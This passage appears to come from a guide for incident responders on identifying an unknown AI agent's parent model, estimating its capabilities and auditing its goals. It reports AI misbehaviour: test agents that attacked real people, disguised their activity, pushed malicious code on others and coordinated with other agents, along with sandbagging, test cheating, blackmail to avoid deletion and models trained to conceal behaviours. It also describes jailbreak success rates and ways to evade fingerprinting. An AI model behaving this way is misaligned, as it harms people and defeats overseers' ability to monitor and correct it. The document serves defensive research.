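Stemma's designers counted two models as related if they belonged to the same family, even if neither was the other's parent. Its result is therefore better evidence that two models share a family than that one descends from the other.

Lack of access to the possible parent is a serious limitation when an agent runs on a closed model. Only the developer can supply the weights that LLMPrint needs, and usually only the developer can supply the full scores that Stemma needs. An outside team would have to use a text-only method. On LeaFBench, these methods do much worse than those that read the weights. Even the best of them, SetPrint, misses about 60% of derived models when its threshold is set to allow 1% false matches.

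A positive result from SetPrint at this threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 40 (40.3% / 1%). If a team tests only one suspected parent, that is substantial evidence that the model was built from it. But a team that checks 100 unrelated candidates at the same threshold should expect about one false match. Zhang and colleagues advise against using Stemma alone to attribute a model, even though its likelihood ratio in their tests was about 88.

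### When the operator resists

Most of this evidence comes from models that nobody altered to defeat the test. Nikolić and colleagues and the designers of Stemma both leave deliberate evasion outside their studies. Stemma's designers drew their probes from a public question set, and they warn that an operator could change a model's behaviour on those questions. They suggest using private questions instead. LeaFBench includes rewritten queries and random noise in the output, but no models that an operator has tailored to the test.

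Hu and colleagues tried to defeat LLMPrint. An attacker who knew the exact prompts and word pairs could train the model to reverse its preferences and escape detection completely, but one who knew only the general method rarely succeeded. Shao and colleagues tried rewording ZeroPrint's queries and adding noise to the answers, and the fingerprints of two models still had similarity scores of 0.865 to 0.913 with the originals. This suggests that simple disguises do not work, but it provides little evidence about whether an operator could train a model specifically to evade ZeroPrint.

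Responders should therefore keep their probes secret. If the operator had a reason to hide the parent model, a failed match is only weak evidence of independent origin. As with fingerprinting, a positive match from answers alone can also mislead, because an operator may imitate another model on purpose.

### Matching outside records

Other organisations' records can identify a system even if its operator has altered the model beyond recognition. In July 2026, shared credentials, a storage account and a hostname connected the Hugging Face intrusion to OpenAI, without any analysis of the model.

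A match requires two parties to find the same unusual detail in records they kept separately. Which details are useful depends on who holds them.

| Record | Who must cooperate | What a match can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of requests to a model | The model's provider | The account and the exact model version |
| Credentials and storage accounts | The services that issued them | That two incidents share an intruder, or a stolen login |
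| Hostnames and network addresses | The company that runs the machine | Where the traffic came from |
| Register of model versions | The developer | Which version a file contains, and who received copies |

The victim should choose details that are rare and hard to guess, such as a long passage of the agent's text or the name of an internal server. It can send some to the provider and withhold others. If the provider then supplies some of the withheld details from its own records, the match is much less likely to be a coincidence. The two sides can compare hashes of credentials instead of sharing them in readable form.

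Timing alone can identify the agent's account when the victim has no distinctive text to search for. An agent on a hosted model has to call its provider before each new decision, so the provider's log should contain a request shortly before each of the agent's actions. Suppose an unrelated account has a 10% chance of making a request in any given two-second window. The chance that it makes one in all of ten chosen windows is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Even if the provider searches a million accounts, the chance that any unrelated one fits is about one in 10,000. This assumes that the windows are independent and the clocks agree. An account that sends requests constantly would fit any pattern, so the provider should exclude such accounts or compare the content as well.

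A record may also lead to the wrong party, because intruders use stolen accounts and other people's machines. A provider's log would show which account paid for the model, but the account holder may be another victim. The provider may also want a legal request before disclosing customer data, and a developer may be reluctant to confirm that its own model was involved. If the attacker runs an open-weight model privately on rented hardware, responders would instead need help from the company that rented it out.

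### The miqu leak

A developer's own records can matter more than any outside test, as one leak shows. In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. The files contained only quantized weights. People who tried the model began to suspect a leak because it performed unusually well and used the same prompt format as models from the French company Mistral.

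Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed within days that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model. He also wrote that Mistral had built the model by retraining Llama 2, and that the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that a developer adds to identify a model.

An outsider comparing miqu's weights with those of public models could at best have traced it to Llama 2. That lineage is correct, but it would have led responders to Meta, which had nothing to do with the leak. To identify the model as Mistral's from its weights, the outsider would have needed Mistral's unpublished copy. A developer that keeps hashes of every version and gives each customer a differently marked copy could quickly confirm such a leak and find out which customer's copy was leaked.

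### What a parent reveals about its descendants

Responders can study a confirmed parent model. If it is open-weight, they can download it and test it on their own machines without alerting the operator. This would give defenders who have only an intruder's logs a rough substitute for the model they cannot reach. Shao and colleagues warn that attackers can also identify the model behind a service and perfect their exploits on a private copy.

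The parent's test results are a reasonable first estimate of what the derived model can do, but later training may have raised or lowered its abilities. Fine-tuning on hacking exercises could make a model much better at hacking than its parent. By contrast, Hu and colleagues found that the Mistral-7B derivatives LLMPrint had missed scored about 20% lower than the original on general benchmarks.

That finding also suggests that a match based on answers gives some information about behaviour, because heavily modified models are more likely to fail the test. A match based on weights gives less, because a fingerprint that can withstand more modification reveals less about how the model has since changed. Zhang and colleagues, for example, chose the matrices for SELF partly because they tend to stay stable when later training changes a model's knowledge or style.

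Propensities are harder to infer from the parent than capabilities. Some arbitrary habits survive in derived models, as Stemma's inherited wrong answers show. Flaws may survive too, so if the parent follows instructions hidden in web pages, responders have good reason to check whether the derived model does the same. But someone with the weights can train a model to comply with dangerous requests that its developer trained it to refuse. The parent's refusals are poor evidence that a derived model would refuse, especially when its operator is already using it in an attack.

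Responders who have the weights of both the parent and the derived model can subtract one set from the other to see where later training made the largest changes. This can show that someone altered the model heavily, but it seldom shows what the alterations do. To find that out, responders have to give both models the same prompts and compare the outputs, starting with prompts that test the behaviour that matters most in the incident.

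## Estimating capabilities in hours

Responders who can query a system, or run its weights, can test what it can do without knowing which model it is. Even a short test can be informative if evaluators have already given the same questions to many known models. If the system does about as well as a known model, responders can start from what others have learned about that model. Responders with trace-only access cannot test the system itself, so they must work from its recorded actions or test a suspected parent model.

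### Placing a system on an existing scale

The psychometric model introduced earlier comes from item response theory, a method in educational testing that places test-takers and questions on one scale. In full, the probability that a system answers a question (an item) correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

θ is again the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the steepness of the curve, which psychometricians call discrimination. A system whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right.

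Evaluators estimate a and b in advance from the answers of known models. During an incident, responders give some of the items to the unknown system and look for the value of θ that makes its right and wrong answers most likely. When n items share the same a and b, and the system gets k of them right, that value is

θ = b + ln(k / (n − k)) / a.

Suppose 20 items have a = 1.5 and b = 0, and the system solves 14. Its estimated ability is ln(14/6) / 1.5, or about 0.56.

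The precision of the estimate depends on how much information the items provide. Each item contributes

I = a²P(1 − P),

and the standard error of θ is one over the square root of the total. Information is highest when P = 0.5. If a system is almost certain to get an item right, responders learn little from seeing it do so.

| 20 items with a = 1.5 | Chance of a correct answer | Information per item | Total information | Standard error |
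|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the system's ability | 0.50 | 0.563 | 11.25 | 0.30 |
| Too easy | 0.95 | 0.107 | 2.14 | 0.68 |

Responders would need 105 of the easy items to get the precision of 20 matched ones. Even with a standard error of 0.30, the 95% range extends about 0.58 on either side of the estimate, so the system's odds of solving an item (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) could be 2.4 times higher or lower than estimated. With 20 easy items, they could be about 7.5 times higher or lower.

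Responders cannot choose matched items in advance, because they do not know the system's ability. Computerized adaptive testing instead chooses items during the test. It starts with an item of medium difficulty, re-estimates θ after each answer, and then picks the unused item that provides the most information at the new estimate. The test ends when the standard error is small enough.

*ATLAS*, the method in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), uses between 30 and 500 questions. It picks each one at random from the five most informative, so that the test does not rely too heavily on one type of question. The minimum matters because early estimates can be far off. For example, the simplest calculation gives an infinite ability estimate for a system that has answered every question correctly so far.

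Adaptive tests also tend to pick items whose discrimination the evaluators overestimated by chance, which makes the result look more precise than it is. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of medical questions, cites earlier psychometric work on this problem. Calibrating the items on more models reduces it.

### How many questions these methods save

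An early approach was to give every model the same shortened benchmark. In 2024, tinyBenchmarks cut large benchmarks to fixed sets of about 100 questions. Adaptive methods go further by giving weak and strong models different questions.

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) calibrated their questions on 102 language models, then tested versions of six others saved at different stages of training. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, their adaptive method predicted model rankings better and gave steadier scores than randomly chosen questions, while using a fiftieth as many.

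They also compared the adaptive method with tinyBenchmarks by using each short test to predict how models would rank on a second benchmark of the same ability. With 100 questions per benchmark, the average error was 9.8 places for tinyBenchmarks and 8.7 for the adaptive method. With only ten questions, the adaptive method's average error was 10.1 places. A test that short could help responders if a service limits queries or its operator might notice a long test.

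*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) has since applied the same selection rule to safety tests, and *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) surveys the wider field of benchmark compression.

These savings may not carry over fully to an incident. Hofmann and colleagues tested models of 2.8 to 65 billion parameters that were still in training, while responders are likely to face a finished, much stronger model. An adaptive test also needs items hard enough for the system it is measuring. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, gave five leading models three sets of advanced high school mathematics problems. Every score fell between 95% and 100%, so no selection from those problems would separate the models well.

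The system's developer may also have trained it on the test questions. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%. The two tests differ in other ways, so training on public questions may explain only part of why the gap is wider on PortBench. Still, an incident team should prefer private questions, especially when it knows nothing about the system's training.

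### Why short questions may not predict long tasks

An agent attacking a network has to complete many steps in sequence, so small differences in reliability compound. If an attack has 32 steps and the agent has a 99% chance of completing each one, it finishes about 73% of the time. At 95% per step, it finishes about 19% of the time. A 20-question test would barely distinguish these two agents, since they would average 19.8 and 19 correct answers. Real agents can retry a failed step, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but short questions seldom test the ability to recover from failure.

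The UK AI Security Institute has measured how much results from the two kinds of test can differ. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short cyber tasks and on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. An attack on the network takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

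The open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, but fell below the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the simulated network. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the network. The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan.

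Long tasks need several runs because results vary. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average but completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A single run would most likely have failed. If the true success rate is 10%, a team needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

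Running that many attempts is affordable. UK AISI puts the cost of a full-length run at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Responders can also run attempts in parallel if they have enough compute, so the total time depends mainly on the length of one run.

### What cyber, autonomy and biology tasks add

Responders cannot tell from a general ability score which dangerous things a system can do, so they also need a few tasks that resemble those things. For cyber abilities, having tasks at several levels of difficulty helps. Of UK AISI's 70 short tasks, 18 are for people with technical training but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and eight for experts. Responders can start in the middle and move up or down, as in an adaptive test.

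Tasks with intermediate milestones provide more information than tasks scored only as pass or fail. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the component that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It awards credit at 16 milestones on the way to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any command on the target. Kimi K3 earned 32% of the available credit, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never achieved arbitrary code execution. The strongest models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

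Both results matter to a defender. The partial credit shows that Kimi K3 can do much of the work of building an exploit, and a skilled attacker might be able to finish it. The 41 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 7%, if we treat the flaws as a random sample of similar ones.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures autonomy with three groups of tasks: basic skills that more dangerous abilities depend on, simplified AI research, and simplified self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers. The replication tasks are the most relevant to an intrusion, because an agent that can set up copies elsewhere may survive when responders shut down the copy they found.

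Biology tasks matter less in most network intrusions, but they could be urgent after a leak of powerful weights. The institute tests models on open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Responders should check what a biology benchmark measures. CAISI's set of sensitive biological questions measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are right, so it tests safeguards and provides little evidence of scientific ability.

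None of these tasks directly measures uplift, which is how much a system improves what people can do. Researchers usually measure uplift by comparing people working with and without the system. Agreed methods are still developing, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduces draft guidance that is open for comment until February 2027. Organising participants takes time, so responders are unlikely to get an uplift estimate during the incident.

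### How long government evaluations take

Evaluations of newly released open-weight models are the closest public comparison to testing an unfamiliar system under time pressure. The table gives the time from each model's release to the completion or publication of its assessment, which includes preparation and writing as well as testing.

| Model | Release | Assessment | Time | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
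| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | November 2025 | Under four weeks | Most capable Chinese model at its release |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Completed 8 July | 22 days | Cyber abilities similar to Opus 4.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | Published 23 July | 7 days | Above GLM-5.2 on cyber tests, well below the strongest models |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | Published 17 September | 34 days | Most cyber-capable open-weight model |

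The report on GLM-5.2 shows how much testing can be done in three weeks. CAISI ran nine capability benchmarks, tested whether attackers could hijack the model when it worked as an agent, and tested its safeguards. It then placed the model on a scale fitted to 35 models and 15 benchmarks, using a simplified item response formula with a = 1 for every item. On this scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A separate scale for cyber abilities put GLM-5.2 close to Opus 4.6, and UK AISI reached the same match with its own short tasks. Because the two teams used different questions, their agreement is good evidence that comparison with known models works.

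The Kimi K3 assessment took a third of the time and produced a less certain answer. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and the way it hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. They estimated overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error was wider than for other models. They could still place Kimi K3 between GLM-5.2 and the strongest models, and tests on the simulated network produced the same ranking. That is probably precise enough for many decisions during an incident.

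Getting a large model to run can be a bottleneck. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, according to *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* by the security research company Irregular. Even at one byte per parameter, its weights do not fit on a single graphics card. In March 2026, CDO Magazine's *NIST Seeks Industry Partners to Host Open-Weight AI Models* reported that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, was looking for contractors who could host such models rapidly. A response team that waits for a leak before arranging hardware may lose most of its first day.

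These evaluators also had advantages that responders may lack. They knew each model's name, and for GLM-5.2 they could use the developer's recommended settings. CAISI checked its installation by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. Responders cannot do that for an unidentified model, but they can run a well-known model through the same tests. If its scores are far below the published ones, the fault is probably in their set-up.

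### Why a test may underestimate a system

A low score can mean that the testers failed to show what the system can do. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Small details can matter. For example, CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5–10% lower without a short instruction from Z.ai about how to format answers. UK AISI thinks it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because it did not tailor its set-up to them, whereas an attacker may have spent weeks tailoring theirs.

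Missing tools and small budgets can also make a model look less capable than it is. A model that cannot install a debugger may fail a task it could otherwise complete, and one that runs out of tokens may have been close to success. Responders should record why each attempt ended and, if many reached the budget limit, raise the limit on a few tasks to see whether the results improve.

Refusals lower the score but provide no evidence about ability. Suppose a system refuses six of the 20 items in the earlier example and solves ten of the other 14. Its estimated ability is 0 if responders count the refusals as failures and about 0.61 if they leave those items out, a difference of roughly two standard errors. The higher estimate assumes that the refused items would have been no harder for the system than the rest, so responders should report both estimates.

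The wording of a request can determine whether a model refuses. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of the safeguards test's ten ExploitBench tasks, even though those tasks involve building real exploits. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of UK AISI's tasks, but a few repeat attempts usually got past the refusals. More elaborate workarounds can distort the measurement. CAISI found that public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so a tester who relied on them could underestimate the model's capabilities.

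Responders who have a model's weights can remove its refusals by training it further. For a closed model, they usually need the provider to switch off the filters around it. CAISI tested the capabilities of American models on versions without those filters, which is one reason outsiders may get lower scores from the publicly available service.

Refusals in a test are weak protection. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI's findings on the previous version are consistent with theirs.

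### Sandbagging

A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. An adaptive test does not protect against this. As the model fails items, the test gives it easier ones and converges on a low ability estimate. The standard error is still small because it covers only chance variation.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested how well investigators can detect sandbagging. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team studied the models' answers, examined their internals and trained them further, but could not reliably distinguish the underperforming models from the honest ones.

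What responders can do depends on their access:

- With black-box access, they can vary the prompt, but the study found this unreliable. One prompt promised 1,000 points for a correct answer and threatened to deduct 10,000 for obvious sandbagging. Another warned the model that it would have to keep improving its answer until it was optimal.
- With weight access, they can train the model on examples of the task done well. In the study, this consistently restored the full performance of the sandbagging models, even with a single correct demonstration.

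Training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement does not prove that a model was sandbagging. This matters less for estimating capability, because the higher score is a better guide to what the model can do, whatever the reason for the first score. Responders should train a copy and keep the original unchanged, since training may also alter the behaviour they want to study.

The method is quick for short questions but harder to apply to a long intrusion task, because somebody first has to produce a correct demonstration. Researchers also tested it on models they had trained to underperform, and a model that learned to underperform during its own training might respond differently.

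Responders can make two quicker checks. They can compare the test results with the incident records. If the system failed a test of something it did unaided in the records, either the test was poor or the system did not try. They can also add some easy items and look for implausible failures. A system with a 95% chance of passing each of ten easy items will fail three or more only about 1% of the time. Such failures could also come from a formatting fault or a refusal, so responders should read the answers before they suspect sandbagging. A normal pattern provides little reassurance, because a capable model could underperform consistently. A model that recognises the test may also behave differently in it.

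### Scores that are too high

Test scores can also overstate an ability when a model finds an unintended route to the answer. In October 2026, Irregular published tests of GLM-5.3. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The model also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it reached some correct answers by cheating.

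Responders should read the transcript of every important success to check how the model succeeded. A model that finds an answer file instead of exploiting the intended flaw has shown that it can search its environment for a shortcut, but not that it has the skill under test. The ability to find shortcuts may be just as relevant to a defender.

### The danger of the tests themselves

Testing an unfamiliar agent can cause a second incident. The UK AI Security Institute's August 2026 report explains how agents in its July cyber tests came to act against real people and organisations. The institute was using seven models to compare two simulated networks.

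AISI had given the agents open internet access to download tools, so they had not broken out of their sandbox. It had also not told them to stay away from real people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the right instructions.

The most persistent agent ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5. After someone publicly challenged its malicious code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also sent files and messages to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed and partly credits human caution. One member of the public, for example, was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment.

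The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, so it discovered the behaviour only on the 28th, when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert, but by then the activity had gone on for up to three days.

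Of the 122 runs, 43 used Mythos 5, and nine of those 43 (about 21%) involved unsanctioned actions. At that rate, a team repeating the test ten times would have about a 90% chance of seeing unsanctioned actions at least once. The calculation assumes that runs are independent, and these were not. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts and files it had left behind. Leaks between runs can therefore distort the measurement as well as increase the danger, because a later agent's success may depend on an earlier agent's work.

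AISI now plans to justify internet access each time, monitor runs as they happen, and check that agents can solve the tasks by the intended route. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends similar controls. Testers should state the limits of the task, use fresh infrastructure for each run and block communication between agents. If an agent needs network access, they should limit it to approved addresses and route its traffic through a monitored gateway. They also need a fast way to stop the agent, and should expect it to exploit mistakes in their set-up.

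These precautions can lower the score, since an agent without internet access cannot download what it needs. Responders can reduce the loss by installing common tools before the test. A local package server is riskier, because OpenAI's agents used one to reach the internet before the Hugging Face intrusion. When the system may already have attacked someone, a somewhat low estimate from a closed environment is better than a more accurate one that puts others at risk.

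## Estimating goals and propensities in hours

Predicting what a system will do is harder than measuring what it can do, partly because behaviour depends heavily on the situation. An agent that can write an exploit has that ability whatever its task, but whether it uses it may depend on how hard the task is and whether there are signs that it is being watched.

The same act can also fit several goals. In their MATS research on this problem, Aditya and Gerson imagine a coding agent that puts a bug in the code that monitors it. That looks like sabotage, but the agent may have been confused or made a mistake, and each cause needs a different fix. Some failures may serve no goal, a possibility Anthropic examined in *The Hot Mess of AI* (January 2026).

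### One theft, four explanations

Suppose a company's logs show that an agent copied a customer database to an outside storage account. At least four explanations fit:

- a human operator ordered the theft
- the agent read a web page or file containing planted instructions and followed them
- the agent was trying to cheat on a task and thought the database would help
- the agent has a lasting aim, such as gathering data, that it pursues from one task to the next.

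The right response depends on the reason for the theft. If a human ordered it, the operator can send another agent once responders stop this one. If planted instructions caused it, responders need to remove the text before other agents read it, and the agent's operator may be a second victim. If the agent was cheating on its task, it will probably stop when the task ends. A lasting aim would be the most serious reason, because other copies of the model might have the same aim.

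| Explanations to separate | Observation that would help |
|---|---|
| Human order or planted instructions | Whether the instruction to take the data first appears in the operator's prompt or in material the agent read later |
| Human order or cheating | Whether the operator's prompt asks for the data, or only sets a task that the data would help with |
| Human order or lasting aim | Whether the agent still seeks data when its operator gives it an unrelated, harmless task |
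| Planted instructions or cheating | Whether the agent sends the data to an address in the planted text or uses it in its own answer |
| Planted instructions or lasting aim | Whether the agent still takes data in a fresh session without the planted text |
| Cheating or lasting aim | Whether the agent ignores the data once it has a legitimate way to complete the task |

A victim with trace-only access can make few of these observations, because the operator's prompt and the agent's answer are usually on someone else's machines. The victim's logs may still contain a natural comparison between sessions. If 40 sessions had the same access and only the six that opened a certain file took data afterward, planted instructions in that file become a much more likely explanation.

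An AI system's behavior can have more than one cause. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to cheat on a test, but some were also carrying out assignments from other agents. Responders should estimate how much each cause contributed before they settle on a single motive.

### Replaying the situation with one change

Responders who can run the system can test an explanation for a behaviour by recreating the situation, changing one part of it and counting how often the behaviour recurs. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a version of this in which investigators first read the model's chain of thought for possible causes, then change the environment to test each one. The paper also provides six practice environments in which models do something concerning.

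In the theft example, responders could restore the agent's session to just before it copied the database. They would then run three versions many times each: one unchanged, one without the suspicious file, and one with a task the agent can complete honestly. If thefts stop only when the file is missing, the file was probably the cause.

Small changes to a prompt can have large effects on a model's behaviour. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment by Hopman and colleagues on models that blackmail people who threaten to delete them, which looks like self-preservation. The prompt told the model to consider how its situation affected its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When the researchers removed that instruction, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. The instruction therefore caused much of the blackmail, though something else must explain the remaining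 18%.

Ten runs of each version would usually reveal a drop that large. Detecting a change in rarer behaviour takes far more runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 1% at the usual 5% significance level, responders would need about 280 runs of each version.

A change can also have effects that responders don't intend. Giving the agent an easier task removes its reason to cheat, but it also shortens the session and leaves less time for any kind of theft. Gerson and Aditya warn that test environments can be contrived in many ways and recommend working to rule these out. It helps to test the same explanation with two different changes, for example by making the task solvable in one version and removing the scoring in another.

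Part of this work can run automatically. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) introduced CHIVE in *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior in the Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. CHIVE is a set of AI agents that finds unexpected behaviour in real use and explains it by editing the prompt and observing what changes.

### The system's account of its own motives

Responders can ask the system why it acted, but the answer is weak evidence. In a new session, the system has no memory of the incident, so it can only read the record and suggest a reason, much as an outsider would.

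A model may also conceal a tendency. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to have hidden behaviours and then to resist questions about them. Afterwards, the models still showed the behaviours but rarely admitted to them.

Confessions can be false too. When Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted the models' internal activity to try to make them more honest, the models often admitted to faults they did not have. If a responder presses a system until it confesses, the confession may reflect the questioning more than the system itself.

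Reasoning that the model wrote during the incident is better evidence because it came before the act, but it can still mislead. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites work by Macar and colleagues on the same kind of blackmail test, in which sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on how often models went on to blackmail. Responders should use written reasoning to choose which explanations to test, and give more weight to the test results.

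### Automated auditing with Petri and Bloom

A replay tests an explanation that responders already have. To find tendencies they have not thought of, they need to observe the system in many situations, which would take people too long to do by hand. In automated auditing, other AI models do most of the work. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for this, in October 2025. An audit has five steps:

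1. A person describes a situation in a short text called a seed. For example, the system might find an administrator's password during routine work.
2. A model called the auditor writes the system prompt, plays the user and invents the output of any tool that the system tries to use.
3. The auditor holds many such conversations. It adapts to the system's replies and can return to an earlier point to try another approach.
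4. A judge model reads each transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deceiving the user.
5. People read the most worrying transcripts to check the scores, and should read a sample of the others.

The simulated tools make this much safer than the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests in July, because the system has no real server to attack. They also limit what the audit can establish, because the auditor may invent output that a real tool would never produce.

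In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each used 181 seeds, producing 362 transcripts per system, and three judges scored each one. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores are largely arbitrary because they depend on how many seeds could bring out a given behaviour. Responders should so run the same seeds on a few known models and report whether the unknown system behaves better or worse than they do.

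Human review can overturn the interpretation of a score. When Anthropic made its scenarios more realistic, several models took fewer drastic, unrequested actions. The transcripts suggested that some models had missed the opportunities for such actions, which now came later and among more ordinary material, so the drop did not necessarily mean that behaviour had improved.

Petri searches widely, while its companion tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. One model interprets a written description of the behaviour, generates scenarios that might elicit it, and simulates the user and tools in each. A judge then scores every conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

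To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand. The best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They also instructed models to show ten unusual behaviours, and Bloom distinguished nine of these from the models' normal conduct. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model already showed about as often as the instructed one.

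The result also depends on which model runs the conversations. One unusual behaviour was becoming increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation continued, and on this the altered and normal models differed by about one point when GPT-5 ran the conversations and about six points when other models did. An elicitation rate therefore means little without the settings that produced it.

Gupta and colleagues took a few days to design and run tests of four behaviours on 16 models. A response team would have to move faster, so it should write its behaviour descriptions before an incident. Anthropic combined the two tools in Petri 3.0 in May 2026 and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* lets a team describe a behaviour in plain language and then writes the seeds.

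### How often auditors find a hidden behaviour

Researchers can check an auditing method only on models whose secrets they know, so they build such models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how people reward AI systems and to conceal that aim. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered the aim. This kind of exercise needs skilled people, and the same teams can't repeat it once they know the answer.

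AuditBench makes the experiment repeatable by using an AI investigator. It contains 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, for example, and others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method.

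The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and could write up to 25,000 tokens. At 50 tokens a second, that takes just over eight minutes, plus time waiting for replies. The investigator then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. Each combination of model and tools had 16 runs.

| What the investigator could use | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
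| Chat and summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and one special prompting method, which the investigator had to operate itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and one special prompting method, with another model generating many prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat and internal adjustments intended to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The special prompting methods take the model out of its usual role. In prefilling, the investigator writes the start of the model's reply. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. In text completion, the model continues a passage that has no chat format. One group of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the investigator tried user sampling on these models, they wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which suggested what to test next.

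Sheshadri and colleagues count these as black-box methods because they don't require access to the model's internals. But commercial chat services rarely let outsiders remove the chat format or write in the user's place. Without the weights, an outside team may therefore be limited to ordinary chat, where about a third of audits succeeded.

Even a successful audit produced ten guesses, and usually at least some were wrong, so a response team would still have to test each one. In the Petri case, the summaries distracted the investigator, which asked the model fewer questions of its own and spent many of them on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The investigator also never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Responders should run each tool on a fixed schedule rather than let an AI agent choose.

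Audit success varied widely with how the model had been trained. Across all the tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession, but 22.2% of the time on models that had learned it from example conversations and received the stronger training. In the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a system that acquired a bad tendency by accident. A failed audit is therefore weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

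### What weights and a parent model add

With weight access, responders can look for signs of a hidden tendency in the numbers a model computes as it works. One method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks these numbers into features people can label. Some AuditBench models were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing particular laws. In one set of tests on such a model, ordinary chat revealed the scepticism in one of 16 runs, and the autoencoder raised that to eight by identifying features about regulation. Prefilling with many generated prompts revealed it in 15.

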